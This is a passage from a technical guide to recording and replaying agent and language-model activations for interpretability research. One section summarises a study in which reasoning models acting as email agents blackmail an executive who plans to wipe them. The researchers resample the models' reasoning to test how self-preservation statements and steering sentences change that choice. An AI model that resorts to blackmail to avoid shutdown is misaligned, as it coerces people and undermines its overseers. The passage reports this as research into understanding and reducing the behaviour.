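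The differences between training groups were less robust. They shrank or vanished when the researchers used only open episodes or replayed the donor's actions. Forced actions cannot explain the smaller gap in the open episodes, where the agents still chose their own actions, though replay might hide a real difference between the groups. Much of the original gap probably came from the closed episodes, which have a pink wall and make up more of the pre-entrance set in groups that use the shortcut more.

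Liu and Borisyuk also warn against relying on replay alone. They noticed that controlling what an agent sees can weaken its representations, and caution that researchers could miss some encodings entirely. They argue that training shapes an agent's representations as part of its policy, so researchers should also study them while the agent follows that policy. They draw a parallel with place cells, neurons whose activity depends on both an animal's location and the task.

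Later work has followed up on the study, though not clearly on its replay method. *BlendRL* (2024), a framework for combining neural and rule-based policies, cites it. *Strategies and Representations Developed by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Liu, Smith and Borisyuk, 2025) examines agents that inflate a virtual balloon for points and earn nothing if it pops. Its abstract describes clustering the agents' network activity but does not mention replayed actions.

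### Does the score measure a plan?

Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the networks encode the planned trajectory rather than the agent's current location. The objections below come from an independent analysis.

A plan here means information in the recurrent state about the route the agent will take if left to act. During replay, however, the labels record the donor's route, which may be different. For example, a late checkpoint trained with p = 0.8 would almost certainly take an open shortcut if left to act, but the researchers can force it towards the long-path entrance. W rose as the agents trained. If the recurrent state held only the agent's own preferred route, W should have been low for the agents that most reliably choose the shortcut, because their states would be much the same on both of the donor's routes, at least until the forced actions had taken them well off their own course.

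The recurrent state may therefore reflect the run so far, such as the direction of travel and the last few views. It may also hold a plan that changes during the run, because the long way becomes the better choice once the agent is close enough to the entrance. W cannot distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher could test them by stopping the replay partway, copying the maze and the recurrent state, letting the network finish the episode several times, and relabeling each step by the route the agent took from there. If these labels separate the activations better than the donor's labels do, the recurrent state probably carries information about the agent's own next route.

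*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* points out that an agent's route does not show whether the network chose it deliberately or only reacted to cues, so recording an agent that acts freely does not settle the matter either. An agent that starts near the entrance and only responds to each view will end up in the pre-entrance set without planning. The two sets overlap in position, but the agent often faces different ways in them, so its sight lines return different distances. Comparing only steps in open mazes with the same position and heading would make the current views match, and any remaining separation would then have to come from memory.

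Liu and Borisyuk have some evidence that the later rise in W reflects more than better encoding of location. The smoothness of single units' activity maps levelled off long before shortcut use did. But W measures the distances between whole-layer states, which could keep growing while smoothness stayed constant.

### How well the donor fits each agent

The replay check used one donor, and Liu and Borisyuk do not say which group it came from or how long it had trained. Its 60% shortcut use is closer to that of some checkpoints than others. Late in training, an agent from the p = 0.1 group ignores the open shortcut about half the time, so the donor's long-path runs are similar to its own. An agent from the p = 0.8 group almost never goes the long way when the shortcut is open, so replaying the donor's long-path runs could push the agent's recurrent state into values that its own behaviour no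 longer produces.

If those values lie far from the usual ones, W can rise because the pre-entrance set has become unfamiliar, even if the network encodes the route no better. The unusual values could also increase D, which would lower W, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the rise, though, the p = 0.8 agents should score well above the p = 0.1 agents late in training. The groups differ only slightly, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main cause, unless the two effects happen to cancel.

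A researcher could test this by calculating how likely each checkpoint's own policy is to choose the donor's actions, separately for shortcut and long-path runs. If W rises mainly at checkpoints where one kind of run has become improbable, the donor is a likely cause. Repeating the replay with several donors would show how much the result depends on this particular donor.

W also needs a baseline. Two finite samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly, so W is normally above zero even when the route doesn't affect the activations. Shuffling the route labels between whole episodes and recalculating W at each checkpoint would estimate this baseline and show whether it changes with training. Whole episodes are the right unit to shuffle because neighbouring steps in an episode have similar activations. For the same reason, the donor's 20 long-path runs provide much less evidence than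 the same number of independent time steps would.

### Which conclusions survive

These problems do not affect the study's behavioural findings, which do not depend on activations. Agents that more often encountered an open shortcut learned to use it sooner.

A narrower form of the main result about the networks also holds. With identical inputs, later checkpoints separated the donor's two routes more strongly than earlier ones, even without the pink wall. Better behaviour during the recording cannot explain this difference, but the experiment does not establish that the stronger separation reflects a plan.

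Liu and Borisyuk also infer from the correlation between W and shortcut use that the encoding helps with advanced navigation. This inference is harder to defend, because both quantities rise during training and would correlate even if neither influenced the other. Comparing groups after equal training is more informative, because by the end the p = 0.1 agents use the shortcut half as often as the p = 0.8 agents. If replay gives the two groups similar values of W, then separating the routes is not enough to make an agent take the shortcut. Separation might still be necessary, which the researchers could test by disrupting it and checking whether shortcut use falls.

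They also conclude that using a landmark to navigate strengthens its encoding more than seeing it often. They scored each unit's landmark sensitivity as the absolute difference between its activity maps from the closed and open episodes. Groups that used the shortcut nearly always ended with average scores above 20, a level at which the two maps look clearly different. But an agent that takes the shortcut follows different routes in the two kinds of episode, so even a unit that responds only to heading could have two different maps. That difference would grow as the agent used the shortcut more. The three checks do not rule out this problem because they tested W, not this score.

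The landmark score also dipped early in training. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the networks were encoding location at the expense of other information. But the activity maps were also becoming smoother at that point, and reducing the noise in two maps reduces the difference between them, which could have contributed to the dip. Noise alone would not obviously explain the researchers' finding that the dip was smaller in agents that saw the pink wall more often.

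Replay could test the landmark score more directly. A donor's long-path run never passes through the shortcut, so a researcher can replay it from the same starting point with the shortcut open and again with it closed. The agent follows the same path both times, and its inputs differ only where a sight line meets the pink wall or the gap it leaves. Any difference in activations must come from the landmark or the opening. Repeating this at every checkpoint would show whether the network's response to them grows with training.

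## How to record an agent acting for itself, with controlled conditions

When an agent chooses its own actions during a recording, the researcher still controls the weights, the starting states, most of the randomness and which recorded steps to compare.

### Making the recording

The researcher begins by freezing the checkpoint. Wijmans and colleagues updated their blind navigation agent at least once every 256 steps during training, and an episode could last 2,000 steps, so a recording made during training could mix several versions of the network within one episode. Some layers also behave differently in training. Dropout sets random units to zero, and batch normalisation keeps adjusting its running averages. The researcher can check that nothing was still changing by replaying the log through the checkpoint and comparing the new activations with the recorded ones.

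Next, the researcher fixes the environment's random seeds and the starting states, as Liu and Borisyuk did with their 50 positions and headings. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a method for training agents, recommends using the same random numbers in all the runs being compared, because this greatly reduces the noise in the differences between them. A common mistake is to let the policy and the environment share one generator. A longer first episode then uses more random numbers and changes the obstacles in the second. Separate generators, reseeded at the start of every episode, prevent this.

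The researcher must also decide whether the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. The second option makes runs easier to repeat, but it changes the policy. An agent that would go left at a fork 60% of the time will always go left, so the recording contains nothing from the right-hand path. In a deterministic environment, 50 runs from one starting state will be identical. Sampling is usually better if the agent samples in normal use.

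A single run of a language model can miss behaviour that the same prompt would produce on another run. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled ten responses to each prompt in six tests of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to both behaviours. Always taking the most likely token does not guarantee a repeatable run either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers even at this setting. Its main explanation, as quoted by the software developer Willison, is that the number of requests a server processes together changes with demand. A researcher should therefore save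 the tokens as well as the seed.

At every step, the log should hold the observation, action, recurrent state and activations, along with the seeds for the episode. Leaving out one input makes an exact replay impossible. The main text of Wijmans and colleagues' paper lists only the goal, position and heading as inputs to the blind agent's network, but the appendix adds the previous action and a signal that the goal is close. A researcher who relied on the main text would therefore log too few inputs. The network's recurrent state consists of a hidden vector and a cell vector in each of three layers, so saving only the hidden vectors would lose half of the memory.

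Labels can also be off by one step. The collision probe reads the recurrent state after the next observation arrives, because the network can't detect until then that the agent failed to move. If the probe read the state one row earlier in the log, it would have to predict the collision. Shifting the labels one step in each direction and recalculating the score usually exposes this error.

The number of episodes to record depends on the rarest situation of interest. If the agent enters a certain room in 2% of episodes, 50 episodes contain one visit on average, with a 36% chance of none. An average of 30 visits requires 1,500 episodes. Counting time steps can hide a shortage of visits, since a thousand steps in the room may all come from one visit.

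Error bars should likewise treat the episode as the unit, because neighbouring steps are so similar. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the error of treating related measurements as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of papers made this error and another 36% may have. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) shows how misleading it can be, using simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and were unrelated to the task. A standard test classified 42% of them as encoding the value of an action, compared with just under 10% when the firing rates did not drift. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a later paper on the same question, accepts that genuine encoding is hard to demonstrate when firing rates and action values both drift slowly. An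 agent's distance from its goal also drifts during an episode, and the activations of units in a recurrent network may too.

If each episode has m steps and any two steps in it have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent steps by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 episodes of 100 steps and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 20.8. The 5,000 steps therefore give about as much information as 240 independent ones, and error bars that treat the steps as independent are 4.6 times too narrow. For language models, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, cites work in which the correct error bars were more than three times as wide as the usual ones.

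One remedy is the hierarchical bootstrap. *Quantification of the effect of hemodynamic occlusion in two-photon imaging*, a study of mouse brains, randomly redrew imaging sites, then neurons within those sites, and averaged the result. It repeated this 10,000 times to see how much the average varied. For an agent, the researcher would redraw houses and then whole episodes within each house. A claim about a training method, rather than one checkpoint, also requires several separately trained networks at the top level. With language models, the top level is often the problem to be solved. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) groups its errors by problem because repeated continuations of the same problem are correlated.

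A probe should also be tested on different episodes from those it was trained on. Otherwise it can score well by matching test steps to nearly identical training steps.

### A map in the blind agent's memory

Wijmans and colleagues used on-policy recording to test whether their blind agent remembers the layout of a house. After the agent navigated to its goal, the researchers saved its final recurrent state. They trained a separate network, the decoder, to turn these states into a floor plan showing where an agent could walk. The decoder made predictions only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had reached. The test covered 5,000 episodes in houses that were new to both the agent and the decoder.

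The score was the area where the predicted and true plans overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. It averaged 32.5%. For comparison, the researchers moved a network with the same structure but random weights along the trained agent's path and trained a decoder on its memory. That decoder scored 12.5%.

The random control network received the trained agent's inputs, as in a prescribed recording, so the 20-point gap must come from the weights. If it had chosen its own actions, it would probably have explored much less of each house, and the gap would have reflected differences in exploration as well as memory.

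The gap does not establish that the memory holds a complete map. The decoder has learned what houses usually look like, and it often draws a second wall parallel to the one the agent walks along. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs this general knowledge. A memory that held only the agent's path might also let the decoder draw a reasonable plan. Training a decoder on the path alone would show how much more the memory contains.

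The researchers also tested whether the memory is useful for navigation. They trained a second agent to use such memories, then gave it the first agent's final recurrent state and sent it from the same start to the same goal. Path efficiency, which counts a failed episode as zero, was 62.9% for the first agent and 85.0% for the second. The second agent cut out detours and took shortcuts across floor the first had never crossed. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

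The 22-point improvement overstates the value of the memory. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of a random network moved along the same path, scored only about 13 points below the one with the trained memory. Some of the rest of the improvement arises because the researchers left out episodes in which the first agent failed, which would by itself raise the first agent's efficiency to about 66%. The random network had received every input from the first trip, but agents given its memory did about as well as those given an empty one, so passing the inputs through an untrained network does not create a useful memory.

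For agents with a depth camera, the random network scored higher on overlap (42.9% versus 40.1%), but the trained network scored higher when walkable and blocked areas counted equally (61.8% versus 53.1%).

### Comparing like with like

When two checkpoints each choose their own actions, the researcher can still use matching, which means comparing them in similar situations. Liu and Borisyuk matched coarsely by calculating their separation score only from open-shortcut episodes.

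In this invented example, a researcher tests a probe on one step from each of 100 episodes per checkpoint. Each step falls into one of four situations, depending on whether the agent is near a door and whether it can see a landmark.

| Situation | Early: steps | Early: accuracy | Late: steps | Late: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the door, landmark visible | 10 | 90% | 60 | 90% |
| Near the door, landmark hidden | 20 | 60% | 20 | 70% |
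| Far from the door, landmark visible | 30 | 80% | 20 | 80% |
| Far from the door, landmark hidden | 40 | 50% | 0 | – |

The probe's overall accuracy rises from 65% at the early checkpoint to 84% at the late one. To match the two sets, the researcher keeps the same number of steps from both checkpoints in each situation, which gives 10, 20 and 20 steps in the first three situations and none in the last. On the matched steps, accuracy is 74% for the early checkpoint and 78% for the late one. Most of the 19-point rise comes from the late agent spending more time where the probe was already accurate. The remaining 4 points come from steps near the door with the landmark hidden.

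Reweighting uses the same idea without discarding as much data. Each step gets the weight

w(z) = q(z) / p(z)

where z is the situation, p(z) is its share of the checkpoint's recorded steps and q(z) is the share it should have. If the first three situations keep the proportions they had early in training, the averages are 75.0% and 78.3%. Neuroscientists make a similar correction for animals that move freely. In *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation*, rats kept returning to an unmarked goal to earn sugar pellets. The researchers divided each neuron's spikes in a small square of floor by the time the rat had spent there, so that popular squares would not appear more active just because the rat visited them more.

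Neither method shows what the late network would do far from the door with the landmark hidden, because the late agent was never recorded there. Even one such step would hardly help, because it would need a weight of 40 to match how often the situation occurred early in training, and the average would then depend heavily on that step.

Matching also doesn't remove differences in variables the researcher left out. *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* points out that a freely moving animal can approach places near a wall only from certain directions. A neuron that responds to direction may therefore seem to respond to place. Matching on heading as well would help, but each extra variable leaves fewer matches. A 30-by-30 grid with 12 headings and a landmark either visible or hidden has 21,600 combinations.

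For agents with memory, the harder problem is controlling for history. Two agents may see the same view from the same place but have different recurrent states because they took different routes. Matching their whole histories would solve this, but independently trained agents may share almost none. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) plotted the states that six agents visited while controlling the same simulated humanoid robot. The states barely overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm, because each agent held the robot in a different posture.

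### Choosing where the agent starts

If an agent rarely reaches a situation by itself, the researcher can place it there and let it choose every action from then on. This also lets the researcher start two checkpoints from the same state.

The starting state may be unfamiliar to the agent, which can make it fail. Lan and colleagues took states from the middle of one agent's successful runs and handed control to another agent. On the humanoid task, agents trained with PPO normally failed 3.9% of the time, but they failed from 81.6% of the states produced by other PPO agents. On a four-legged robot, which falls over less easily, the failure rate after a handover was only 3.5%. A recording made after a handover can therefore be on-policy and still come from an agent that is failing at its task.

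Many agents estimate a value, which is the reward they expect from the current state onward, and a low estimate can be a sign that the agent will fail. When Lan and colleagues handed the humanoid to agents trained with SAC (soft actor-critic), the estimate averaged 590 on states the agents had reached themselves. On states reached by other SAC agents, it averaged about 305 when the agent taking over went on to succeed and 103 when it failed.

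An agent with memory also needs a suitable recurrent state. Setting that state to zeros removes the agent's history, as in Wijmans and colleagues' test with shortened memories. They note that this put their agent in an unusual position, because an agent starting at that point might not have taken the same actions. Copying another checkpoint's recurrent state may not work either, since the two networks can use the same unit for different things. The researcher can instead run the donor's earlier inputs through the new network before letting it act, but those steps count as prescribed recording.

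Branching avoids these problems when the agent reached the state by itself. The researcher saves the environment and the agent's recurrent state, lets the agent finish the episode, then restores both and lets it finish again with different random numbers. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* calls a version of this the "vine" method, because short runs branch off a longer one, and notes that it requires a system that can return to any earlier state. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to training language-model agents. The method saves the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer where it works, at steps where the model's next action is uncertain, and samples several continuations from each saved point.

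Every branch shares the activations at the branching point, so a researcher can label those activations with the results of many continuations. If an agent takes the shortcut in 14 of 20 continuations, the researcher can use 70% as the label and test whether a probe can predict that figure from the activations. The label is an estimate of the true probability that the agent takes the shortcut. When that probability is 50%, the estimate's standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 continuations and 5 points with 100.

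A saved environment may also be incomplete, because a sandbox can depend on a clock or an outside website that the researcher did not save. The problem shows up when the same actions, repeated from the same saved point, produce different observations.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

With language models, branching is called resampling. The researcher keeps the text up to a chosen point and lets the model generate the rest again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) uses resampling to study which sentences in a model's written reasoning affect its decision. In the main scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model that afternoon. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence.

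To measure a sentence's importance, the researchers selected continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning and compared their final outcomes with those that followed the original sentence. Models often return to an idea a few sentences after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until it no longer reappeared and counted the rounds. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

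Macar and colleagues then tested whether adding a sentence could steer the model away from blackmail. The added sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested a pause or otherwise prompted the model to reconsider. The researchers call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the preceding reasoning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

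They judged the immediate effect from the 128 characters on either side of the added sentence:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Maths: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
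| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as sentences inserted from the other three sources. Mostly, this was because it more often acknowledged resampled sentences without changing its plan. The share of changed plans rose by only a few percentage points. The final decisions differed far more, since some kinds of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail, while sentences from the other sources usually changed the blackmail rate very little. The results were similar when the researchers chose random positions instead of the most influential ones.

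The maths results were the opposite, at least for the immediate effect. The model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Resampling may therefore be better only for certain kinds of task.

The comparison also varies the content of the sentences along with their source. A resampled sentence can refer to the idea just before it, as in "However, that's speculative", while many of the others are as general as "But I'm not sure". The model may therefore be responding to the more specific content, regardless of who wrote it. As a partial check, the researchers had an AI agent construct sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so choosing likely words was not enough to eliminate the difference.

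Macar and colleagues measured text and decisions, not activations, so they did not test whether a probe would score differently on resampled and inserted sentences. Their results still give researchers a reason to be careful. If someone inserts "I'm not sure" and finds no trace of doubt in the activations, the sentence may have had little effect on the model, which might still encode doubt that arises without the insertion.

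Kortukov and colleagues combined resampling with activation recording. They cut each response after every sentence, sampled ten continuations, and used the share that showed a certain behaviour as the label. A probe trained on activations at the ends of sentences was 64% to 91% accurate at predicting which outcome was more likely. A probe trained only on activations from final answers was much worse at predicting the outcome from earlier sentences, so recording a model only after it has decided can miss what it encodes beforehand. The first probe may be detecting clues in the text so far, which another reader could also notice, rather than a separate plan. The study did not compare the model's own reasoning with inserted text.

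The computation required limits how much researchers can use this approach. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that analysing one piece of reasoning can require millions of tokens, and that estimates from a few samples are noisy. It finds that resampling at intervals makes better use of the samples than resampling at every step.

Sentences that the model almost never writes are harder still to obtain. If a target sentence appears in one of every 1,000 samples on average, 100 samples have less than a 10% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000. Even then, the model may have written the sentence only in a very unusual continuation. *Thought Branches* does not establish whether such rare sentences still influence the model more than handwritten ones, or whether the activations that follow them resemble those in the model's ordinary reasoning.

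## How to build and replay a fixed set of inputs

To compare how two networks respond to the same experience, a researcher has to choose a donor to supply the experience, replay it to both networks, and initialize each network's memory correctly. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a difference in activations unrelated to what the networks learned. Testing the replay code and checking how well the donor suits each network will catch many of these mistakes.

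### Replaying actions, observations or hand-built inputs

Observation replay is the safest choice when the researcher only wants to know whether the weights make a difference, because every network receives identical inputs. Action replay needs a working simulator, but it lets the researcher change the environment while keeping the route, for example by repainting a landmark. It also allows comparisons between networks with different sensors, since the simulator can turn one route into camera images for one network and depth readings for another. Hand-built inputs are best for isolating a single variable, as when Suau and colleagues changed only the colour of the signal in their T-maze.

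Action replay keeps the observations constant only in a deterministic environment such as Liu and Borisyuk's maze. If each forward move had a 5% chance of failing, and the donor made 20 without a failure, a replay would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of doing the same. After one failed move, the agent is a step behind, so the donor's next turn comes too early and the agent may spend the rest of the episode facing a wall.

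If all the randomness comes from a seeded generator inside the simulator, replaying the seed along with the actions solves this problem. Other players are harder to control. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. If a researcher pairs each checkpoint with its own copy, the opponent changes from one recording to the next. Using one frozen opponent throughout, or replaying the opponent's actions too, prevents this.

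Live tools cause similar problems for language-model agents. A web search can return different results a week later, and a command that creates a folder fails the second time if the folder still exists. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's computer removes the folder but doesn't bring back the original search results, so the researcher has to feed in stored ones (observation replay). Comparing a checksum of every observation across checkpoints shows the first step where two replays differ.

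Observation replay can go wrong when agents rescale their observations by a running mean and standard deviation, which change during training. A wall 60 units away may count as nearer than average at one checkpoint and farther than average at another. If the researcher stores the rescaled numbers, every checkpoint receives the donor's scaling instead of its own. Storing the raw observations and applying each checkpoint's own scaling is usually better. The scaling then counts as part of the network.

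### Choosing donors

| Donor | What the record contains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Wandering and wrong turns | Few successes |
| Late checkpoint | Direct, successful routes | Narrow coverage and strong correlations between variables |
| Random policy | Actions that do not depend on the situation | Rarely gets far from the start |
| Person | Skilled behaviour that no checkpoint produced | May rely on information that the agent cannot observe |
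| Script | Any route the researcher wants, including routes chosen by coin toss | Sequences that no trained agent would produce |

Random behaviour works well in small environments. To plot what their networks had learned about a ring of ten positions, Schlegel and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2023) collected 1,000 steps of recurrent states. An agent that moves left or right at random visits all ten positions in 45 steps on average, so 1,000 steps are plenty. On a ring of 1,000 positions, the average would be about 500,000 steps. They warn that random data could leave large parts of bigger environments unseen, and argue that researchers should keep each trajectory coherent and also choose policies that cover the range of possible interactions.

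Splicing in observations from another run is the quickest way to fill a gap in coverage, but it can make the trajectory incoherent. The researcher can instead switch donors in the middle of an episode. For example, a late checkpoint might walk to a distant room, and a random policy might then explore it. The trajectory stays coherent because the environment produced all of it in one continuous episode.

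A single donor can favour the checkpoints that behave like it. A crossed design with several donors reveals this, as in these invented scores:

| | Early donor | Late donor | Scripted donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Late checkpoint | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Change | −0.07 | +0.23 | +0.10 |

A researcher who used only the early donor would conclude that the encoding weakened during training, while one who used only the late donor would report a gain more than twice as large as with the script. Each checkpoint scores highest with the donor most like itself, so both the size and the direction of the change depend on the donor. The script may also resemble one checkpoint more than the other, so it is not necessarily a fair choice. If the late checkpoint had scored higher by a similar amount with all three donors, it would be much safer to conclude that the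 encoding strengthened.

It helps to use several donors of each kind, because a single late checkpoint may behave unusually. Taking donors from training runs outside the comparison prevents any network from replaying its own experience. However, these donors may visit states that are unfamiliar to every network in the comparison. Lan and colleagues' humanoid agents shared almost no states, even when the same algorithm had trained them.

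### Starting the recurrent state

If the donor's log contains complete episodes, the researcher should start each network at the beginning of the episode, with the initial state it had in training. That state is often all zeros, but Schlegel and colleagues' agents learned their initial state along with their weights, so setting it to zeros would start them from a state they were not trained to start from.

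Sometimes a replay has to begin partway through an episode, perhaps because the log contains only fragments. If the log includes the donor's recurrent state at that point, copying it works perfectly when the network under study has the donor's weights. With any other weights, the stored state is stale. Suppose a unit was positive after left turns early in training but after right turns later. A value of 0.9 that the early network stored after a left turn would start the later network as if it had just turned right.

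Agents that learn from stored experience have the same problem, because their weights change between storing a sequence and learning from it. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied how this delay makes representations drift and stored states go stale. They used their results to improve training, and their agent quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games.

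Schlegel and colleagues write that it is common either to use the stale state anyway or to warm the network up on earlier steps of the episode. They also tried adjusting the stored states during training along with the weights, and found little difference from using stale states. But this finding is about how well agents learn, and a stale state that does little harm to learning could still distort a recording.

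Warming up the network, or burn-in, is the better option for recordings. The researcher starts the network from zeros, feeds it the k steps before the first step of interest, and discards the activations from those k steps. To choose k, they can replay some complete episodes and increase k until burn-in gives nearly the same states as the full replay. If the influence of the starting state shrinks by 10% per step, it takes 44 steps to fall to 1%, and if it shrinks by 1% per step, it takes 459.

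Burn-in cannot recover information that appeared only before it started. In one of Schlegel and colleagues' mazes, only the first position reveals which way to turn at the end of a corridor, so the replay has to include the first step. If burn-in starts in the corridor, the network never receives this information, and a probe will fail to find it even in a network capable of retaining it.

When the network takes the previous action as an input, feeding in its own choice instead of the donor's may pair a left turn with a view that could only follow a right turn. This error is especially serious in a design that Schlegel and colleagues call multiplicative. If each possible action has its own input, this design in effect gives each action its own weight matrix, so the wrong action applies the wrong weights to the observation.

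The replay must pair the observation at step t with the action from step t − 1, and the first step needs the same placeholder as in training. If the previous reward is an input, the replay must also clip or rescale it as in training. If the donor earned its rewards on a different task, the researcher has to recompute them for the network's training task.

Supplying the donor's actions can affect what a probe finds. In Schlegel and colleagues' plots for the ring, the states of one type of network clustered strongly by the last action, though they also reflected position. In such a network, a probe trained to predict the next turn may succeed only because the donor tends to repeat its last turn.

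### Checking the replay

The following procedure combines the two checks. For each checkpoint:

1. Freeze the weights. From one of the checkpoint's own episodes, load the starting state, every input and the recorded activations hₜ.
2. Feed the inputs back in order and save the new activations h′ₜ.
3. At each step, compute dₜ = ‖h′ₜ − hₜ‖ / ‖hₜ‖, the size of the difference relative to the original activations. If any dₜ exceeds the tolerance, find the cause before continuing.
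4. Restart the checkpoint from its proper initial state and feed it the donor's inputs.
5. At each step, save pₜ, the probability that the checkpoint gives to the donor's action.
6. Add up log pₜ over the episode and note the lowest pₜ.

The first three steps are the self-replay check. The timestep where the difference first appears is a clue to its cause. If it appears at the first timestep, the starting state or the input scaling is probably wrong. If it begins at the second, the previous action or reward may be missing or misaligned. A sudden jump later in the episode suggests that the log is missing an input that rarely changes, such as the blind agent's signal that the goal is close. Tiny differences that grow slowly are usually due to rounding.

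### How much difference to tolerate

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.008. Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough to round the total up to about 1.008, but adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each result rounds back down. The order of additions on a graphics processor depends on the hardware and on how many prompts it processes together.

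These differences have large effects when a model generates text freely. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and did not vary in 32-bit precision. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, and the model then generates every later token from different text. Replaying the saved tokens keeps the text the same, so only the numerical differences remain.

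The saved record must contain token IDs, not just text, because converting tokens to text and back can produce a different sequence of tokens (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026, *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*).

When the preceding text is identical, most token probabilities differ little between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models 50 times each on a single processor, alongside other prompts, and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Variation increased with batch size and was concentrated in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, although the logits, the raw outputs from which the model calculates probabilities, varied by similar amounts across the full range. A researcher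 who compares only probabilities can therefore miss numerical differences where the model is confident.

Researchers often generate text with one program, such as the fast inference engine vLLM, and process it again with another, such as Hugging Face Transformers. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared these two programs using the same weights. Across three models, the log-probabilities of the generated tokens differed by 0.0004 to 0.0007 on average. The difference was zero when both passes used the same implementation, with routines whose results do not depend on batch size. Raising the precision in only one program did not always help, and for two of the models, raising it there in one component alone slightly increased the mismatch.

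An average can also hide large differences at a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two programs on a sentence that begins "The problem states that". They gave most words similar probabilities, but where the first had chosen "that", the second gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In training runs with a smaller model, the largest differences in log-probability were close to 1, so one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

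Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, are more prone to such extremes. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found only small, bounded differences in a model without this design. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference sometimes sent a token to another subnetwork, and the effect spread through the later layers. A single large dₜ in such a model therefore does not necessarily indicate a bug. Saving the choice of subnetworks for each token and reusing it in the replay removes this source of error.

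Yu and colleagues also found that when the mismatch is measured in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), it hardly depends on the model's confidence. A shift of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but a probability of 0.990 only to 0.991. A single log-odds tolerance can therefore work for both confident and unconfident tokens.

These studies measured output probabilities, so they do not provide a tolerance for hidden activations. The researcher can get one by replaying the same record several times, both at the usual batch size and at another, and measuring how much dₜ varies. The tolerance depends heavily on the number format, because rounding can change a single number by up to 0.4% in BF16 but by only about 0.000006% in 32-bit precision. A dₜ of 0.001 would be unremarkable in a BF16 language model but suspicious in a small maze agent running in 32-bit precision.

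The last test is whether the differences affect the result. If a probe scores 0.800 on the original activations and 0.802 on the replayed ones, rounding could explain a gap of 0.003 between checkpoints but not a gap of 0.10.

### Checking how well the donor fits

Suppose two checkpoints replay the same 20 actions from a donor. The first gives those actions a mean probability of 0.8, and the second gives them 0.1. If every step had the mean probability, the likelihood of the whole sequence would be 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, for the first checkpoint and 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, for the second. Given the same observations, the first might choose this sequence on its own about once in 90 attempts, while the second would practically never choose it.

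Using the mean simplifies this calculation but can be misleading. Sixteen actions with a probability of 1 and four with a probability of 0 also have a mean of 0.8, yet the checkpoint would never produce that sequence. The procedure therefore sums log-probabilities and records the lowest pₜ.

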